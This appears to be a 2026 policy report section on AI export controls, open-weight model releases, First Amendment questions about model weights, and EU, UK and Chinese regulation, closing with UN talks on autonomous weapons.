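*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce those risks, "but only at the right chokepoints". This fits Khawam's earlier point, made with Tim Schnabel about the June order, that export law suits separate transfers of fixed information between known parties. A file published for the whole world has no known recipient who could be refused a licence. Controls could instead apply at three other points, where the recipient is known.

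The first is weights that nobody has published. Export law can cover a company that copies them to a data centre abroad, because the transfer has a sender, a recipient and a file. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025, since abandoned, controlled such transfers. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule barred exports of the most capable closed models' weights to one group of countries. In the rest of the world, only companies based in the United States or a close ally could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards. The rule exempted open-weight models. A similar rule would not affect the models people can already download, but it would make the next model like Mythos harder to steal.

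Chip controls work more slowly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. With fewer chips, Chinese laboratories have fewer chances to train a rival to the best American models, so chip controls probably lengthen the lag. They do little to stop an attacker who already has a model, because one person's attack needs few chips.

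Companies that run open-weight models for customers can also enforce controls. Few people own the hardware to run a 1.56-terabyte model, so most rent access from a host, which can check identities, watch for abuse and close accounts much as Anthropic does. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors scrapping export controls that don't work, but argues that the firms providing access are often the best place to act. A serious criminal could still rent bare machines under a false name or use a host in a country that doesn't cooperate, though casual offenders might not bother.

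Using export law against hosts raises the same unsettled question that Harvard Law Review raised about Fable 5, whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. If it does, the result would be odder here, because an American host would need a licence to let a Canadian use a Chinese model that she could download herself. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to vet their users, which would defeat the purpose of openness, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. It prefers to judge each model separately.

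### The fight over Kimi K3

American officials came close to trying a much blunter control in July 2026. That month Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a leading programming ranking, with the weights to follow on the 27th. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release had packed a year of unresolved policy arguments into one news cycle. The White House accused China of stealing from Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Tech Policy Press reported that administration officials had suggested retaliating for the alleged distillation with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said sanctions were "on the table".

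American companies objected almost at once, in two open letters. Huxiu's *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes both. The first, on 22 July, came from 179 start-ups. Nearly half of those surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open-weight models, and the start-ups warned that a ban would put many of them out of business. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and 21 others published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and objected to treating lawful distillation as theft. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that they also warned that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese systems. The second letter had 133 signatories by 28 July, and Lawfare later counted more than 230.

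The signatories had their own interests. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, notes that none of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and free models give people more reason to buy chips. OpenAI, which does sell access to closed models, signed a few days later.

Anthropic had not signed the letter by 28 July. That is weak evidence that it wanted a ban on cheap Chinese competitors, because it could, for instance, have objected only to the passage on distillation. Still, a ban might have suited it, since it was the supposed victim of the theft and earns its money from hosted access.

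The ban would have been seriously flawed as a safety measure, because a start-up in Texas would obey it and rebuild its product, while a criminal would download the weights from a mirror site. In the formula, *s* would be close to zero. The ban makes more sense as a penalty for distillation, because Moonshot would lose American customers, but then the government should have had to prove the distillation.

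There was no ban as of mid-October. Zhou found that the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, its export blacklist, or issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. The response combined technical defences by the companies, limits on what government agencies may buy, and support for American open-weight models.

Tech Policy Press thought the industry was right to oppose a ban but wrong to suggest that open models need no risk rules. The government's voluntary review reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An American company's closed model may therefore be reviewed while an open model of similar ability is released without review.

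### The case for publishing weights

Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach linked to OpenAI. Such models help in an emergency because defenders can use them to examine attack code that a hosted model's classifiers may block. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The critic Papadatos, whom The Next Web also quotes, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

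A test by Epoch AI supports Papadatos. Firefox's developers publish their security fixes in the open, sometimes before the repaired browser reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) had GLM-5.3 work out which flaws such fixes repaired. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. In each case, the developers had already written the fix, but the attack was ready before users received it.

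A run of critical flaws in the autumn, which people had started to call "Black October", unsettled Lambert, a regular commentator on open models. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise. He also thought that overworked emergency teams looked like "the system working", since the extra work came from patching.

Research is a less disputed benefit of open weights. Even AISI, which warns about their risks, has a safety team that depends on them. A government that restricted their publication would need to give such researchers another way to access the models.

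The argument from independence has become much stronger since June. Everyone who had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model in one evening because of a letter to Anthropic that they had no part in. A company running a downloaded model would have been unaffected. Just Security expects most governments, universities and start-ups to build on open models, since they can't afford to train their own or to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. It argues that they will use Chinese open models if America stops supplying its own.

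Many American users and start-ups have already turned to Chinese models. Huxiu cites figures that these models have handled up to 46% of American AI use, measured by the amount of text processed, and that 80% of the open-source AI start-ups pitching to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz build on them. The figures circulated in a campaign against a ban, so they may be the most striking ones available. The independence that start-ups gain from downloading a model is also limited. Nobody can take back the version they have, but they have no claim on the next one, and Beijing may decide not to allow its release.

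### Are weights speech?

An American law against publishing weights would be challenged in court under the First Amendment, which protects speech. Courts are especially reluctant to allow "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs, but they have not decided whether weights count as speech. The closest cases are about publishing encryption software and information on the hydrogen bomb.

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to post his encryption program's source code online. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court in California ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint on speech. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the rules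 gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no real review by a judge. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the ruling never became binding.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) did leave a precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming, but added that judges may consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. In practice, courts usually apply an intermediate standard, under which the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and may not restrict much more speech than that interest requires.

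Weights don't fit neatly into either case. Nobody can read a trillion numbers the way a programmer reads source code, and in that respect weights are more like object code, on which the *Bernstein* majority expressly gave no opinion. But researchers publish weights for other researchers to study, which is communication of a sort, and weights embody a developer's choices about how a model should answer. A court could plausibly give weights limited protection as speech and still uphold a narrow restriction.

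The government's best precedent is probably *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which its writer had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked it, reasoning that wrongly restricting speech was less serious than allowing a publication that might contribute to nuclear war. The order lasted about six months. Then a newspaper printed a letter with much the same information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran its article.

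The bomb case is a good argument for controlling weights, but it also shows why such a control may not last. Once somebody else had published, the injunction no longer prevented anything. A government trying to stop a laboratory from releasing a model today would face the same difficulty if a similar model were already on Hugging Face. It would have to show that the ban served its purpose, which would make marginal risk a question of law as well as policy.

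Although Chinese companies publishing from China can't claim First Amendment rights, their American users can. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it. An American researcher who wanted to download Kimi's weights could argue that she has the same right to receive them, but she would have to persuade the court that weights are protected speech, as a pamphlet is.

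Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short fixed time, to go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and to carry the burden of proof there. The judge then had to make a prompt final decision.

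Suppose a laboratory told the Commerce Department that it planned to publish a model's weights. Under rules like these, the department might have 14 days to test the model. If it found nothing or took no action, the laboratory could publish. To stop the release, officials would have to show a judge, in a closed hearing if necessary, what the model could do that downloadable models could not. Because the weights could not be recalled once thousands of people had copied them, publication would wait until the judge ruled.

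Anthropic had none of these safeguards in June, when it had to apply for a licence and the officials deciding had no deadline. The safeguards would slow the government somewhat. But a request to hold back weights is one of the few cases where a short wait does little harm to either side, as long as the judge rules well before the five months are up.

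## How do governments outside the United States justify and apply controls?

China controls public AI services mainly to decide what its people may read. The European Union (EU) regulates models to protect safety and fundamental rights, and the United Kingdom tests them but can't block their release. The table compares their reasons and powers with those of the United States.

| Government | Main reason given | Main instrument | Power to stop a release | Disinformation |
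|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | National security and social stability | Registration of public services | Yes, for services offered to the public in mainland China | Banned, as the state defines it |
| EU | Safety and fundamental rights | Duties on developers, backed by fines | Yes, but with no approval required before launch | A reason for labelling and a recognised risk of powerful models |
| UK | Security and crime | Voluntary testing | No | Left to laws on online platforms and foreign interference |
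| US | Cyberattacks and foreign military use | Voluntary review and export controls | Disputed, but used in June 2026 | Almost absent |

### China registers the service

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers almost every popular chatbot. Their stated purposes include national security and the public interest. The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, damages social stability or spreads harmful falsehoods.

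A technical standard specifies how companies must test for this. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it is supposed to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss politics at all.

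The exam mostly tests what a model says, so a model that could take over a company's network might pass it easily. It also applies to services, not to model files that people can download. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had fine-tuned to answer questions the original avoided, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Chinese regulators could not stop people outside China from using that version.

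Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Providers must usually add a visible label, and must put another in the file's metadata, the hidden information stored with it. Social media platforms must check the metadata of uploads and label content that it identifies as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the platform finds signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI content. A user can ask a provider to leave out the visible label, but must accept responsibility for the content, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

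These rules against AI disinformation are among the strictest anywhere, but officials decide what counts as false, so they can also use the rules to suppress a true report of a collapsed dam. The rules also don't seem to restrain the state abroad. The person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister was apparently doing official work.

China has been more cautious about limiting the models themselves. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 with its first article on AI, which provides for research support and closer monitoring of risks but sets no test for releasing a model. China has required export licences for some AI techniques, such as personalised recommendation, since 2020. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied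 with export law. China has no general ban on publishing model weights, and Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

### The European Union regulates the developer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, while supporting innovation. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 17 trillion fragments, would just cross the line:

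6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

A developer can work this out before training starts, which is impossible with the classified American threshold. But computing power is a crude measure of danger. A small model distilled from a large one may be more capable than an older model that took far more computing to train. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can therefore add models below the EU threshold.

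The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties also cover open-weight models, which the American review reportedly leaves out. But the duties would be hard to enforce against a foreign laboratory once it had published the weights.

The Commission can demand access to a model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, but it does not approve models in advance. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Except in urgent cases, the company gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic had in June.

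Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the enforcement powers of the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission was already seeking access to models before then. In May it said it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their latest models, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.

#### What the amendments changed

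The EU spent much of 2026 loosening the AI Act. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) gives Europe's competitiveness as the reason. The Council, which represents the member states, also promised "greater legal certainty" in a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service as *Artificial Intelligence*. The amendments took effect on 27 July, three days after publication, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

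| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes; hidden marks on the output of new AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Hidden marks on the output of older systems; a ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material |
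| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, delayed by 16 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for AI in regulated products such as machinery, delayed by a year |

The longest delays are for businesses that use AI in sensitive areas. The duties on the most powerful models are the nearest European equivalent of the American controls, and they were not delayed.

#### Labels, and the reason for them

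The act's preamble justifies labelling by citing the dangers of misinformation and manipulation "at scale", fraud and impersonation. A company whose system generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, says that systems on sale before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that this delay did not cover the other disclosure rules. Since August, anyone who publishes a deepfake has had to disclose that it is one. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to Cobalt, another law firm, the Commission has published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

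The exception for reviewed text makes sense for newspapers, but a fake news site could claim it too. The French agency behind 70 such sites could have named an editor and published its rewritten articles without a label. A propagandist running a downloaded model can also leave out the hidden mark. Labelling will probably do more to help honest publishers show where their content came from than to stop organised propaganda.

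The preamble also lists disinformation among the possible systemic risks of powerful models, next to cyberattacks and biological weapons. The EU's voluntary code for developers, published in July 2025, more specifically calls for developers to assess "harmful manipulation", which includes changing people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion or deception. This is worth testing, given the results of the persuasion experiments. But a small model trained to persuade did about as well as a much larger one, so a rule that starts at 10²⁵ calculations could miss some models that pose this risk.

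#### Military use is outside the act

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. According to its preamble, this is because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and because international law is better suited to regulating the conduct of war.

The exclusion depends on how a system is used. The act does not cover a system that an army buys to sort intelligence reports, but it does cover the interior ministry's later use of the same system to sort asylum applications. A general-purpose model on public sale also remains covered even if some of its customers are soldiers. The act therefore does not regulate the quality of a targeting summary, though the company that built the underlying model may still have to test it for other risks.

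### The United Kingdom tests, and asks

AISI is part of a government department and not a regulator. Companies voluntarily give it early access to models, and they may release a model whatever it finds. If its testers discovered a universal jailbreak the day before a launch, they could tell the company and warn ministers, but they could not order a delay. In 2024 the government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but AISI still depends on companies' consent.

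AISI's lack of power has some advantages. A company risks less by showing an unfinished model to a tester who can't ban it, and AISI has published more about models' cyber abilities than American officials have. But its access depends on foreign companies and, increasingly, on their government. Lutnick's June order would have shut out British testers along with other foreigners.

In February 2025, the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name. It announced that AISI would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not focus on freedom of speech. This resembles the American approach, although AISI researchers helped run the large experiments on political persuasion.

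Britain deals with disinformation through other laws. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to interfere in British politics for a foreign power, for example by misrepresenting one's identity. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to reduce the risk that material from such interference spreads, and the EU's Digital Services Act places similar duties on the largest platforms. Neither British law depends on whether someone used AI. That may be an advantage, because the known operations had plenty of text but struggled to find an audience, and platforms control what reaches an audience.

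### What the June cut-off did to America's allies

Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that Washington's order was the first export control to target specific AI models. The order made no distinction between allies and adversaries. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it showed that the EU needed its own AI, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

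The way the order ended gave them another argument, because according to Sobhan, Lutnick could impose it again if Anthropic broke its promises to the government or circumstances changed. A hospital in Lyon that relies on Fable 5 therefore depends on an agreement between an American company and an American official, and cannot enforce it.

This is a good reason to have a substitute ready, but it doesn't show that Europe can build a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that only about 18% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. European companies would have to share that 18% with Japan, the Gulf states and others.

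Most users, such as hospitals, could keep working through another cut-off with a downloaded model several months behind the frontier, although the strongest of those models is Chinese. Armed forces have more reason to want a domestic supplier. Some governments had accepted the case for one before the cut-off strengthened it. Before the June order, for example, France's defence ministry had signed an agreement with the French company Mistral to run the company's models on French infrastructure.

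China had less to lose, because Anthropic already refused to sell there, but its diplomats object to Western restrictions more broadly. In December the UN General Assembly again adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. China's foreign ministry said that building technological barriers went against the will of the people, according to the state broadcaster CGTN. The complaint will appeal to countries that lost Fable 5 overnight, but it is less convincing because China also keeps a list of technologies that companies may not freely export.

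### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group chaired by the Netherlands has been drafting possible rules since 2024. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported its draft as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons (Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)).

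The convention's review conference in November was supposed to decide what to do with this work. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 of the convention's 128 members supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But every decision needs consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and left open whether it will be binding.

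The wording was weaker than most states wanted. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that Russia had insisted on dropping the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The result seems little more than permission to keep talking, though the September definition gives the talks a firmer basis.

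Few states vote against General Assembly resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons. These resolutions are not binding, and no state can veto them. In December 2024 the Assembly passed one by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). A year later a similar text passed in committee by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The United States voted against this text after voting for the 2024 resolution. In 2026, 163 states voted in favour of a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

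The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Rauf mentions the "Oslo Process", in which states that had failed to get a ban on cluster bombs through the same convention wrote their own treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably also lack the states with the most advanced weapons, but it could still discourage their allies from buying or hosting them.

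Even a strong treaty would not cover most of what armed forces now do with frontier models. A language model that summarizes intelligence for an officer falls outside the definition, even if it badly misleads the officer, because it doesn't select or attack targets by itself.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover military uses of AI, but only through voluntary principles. At Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and training for the people who use the systems. The United States and China both declined to sign.
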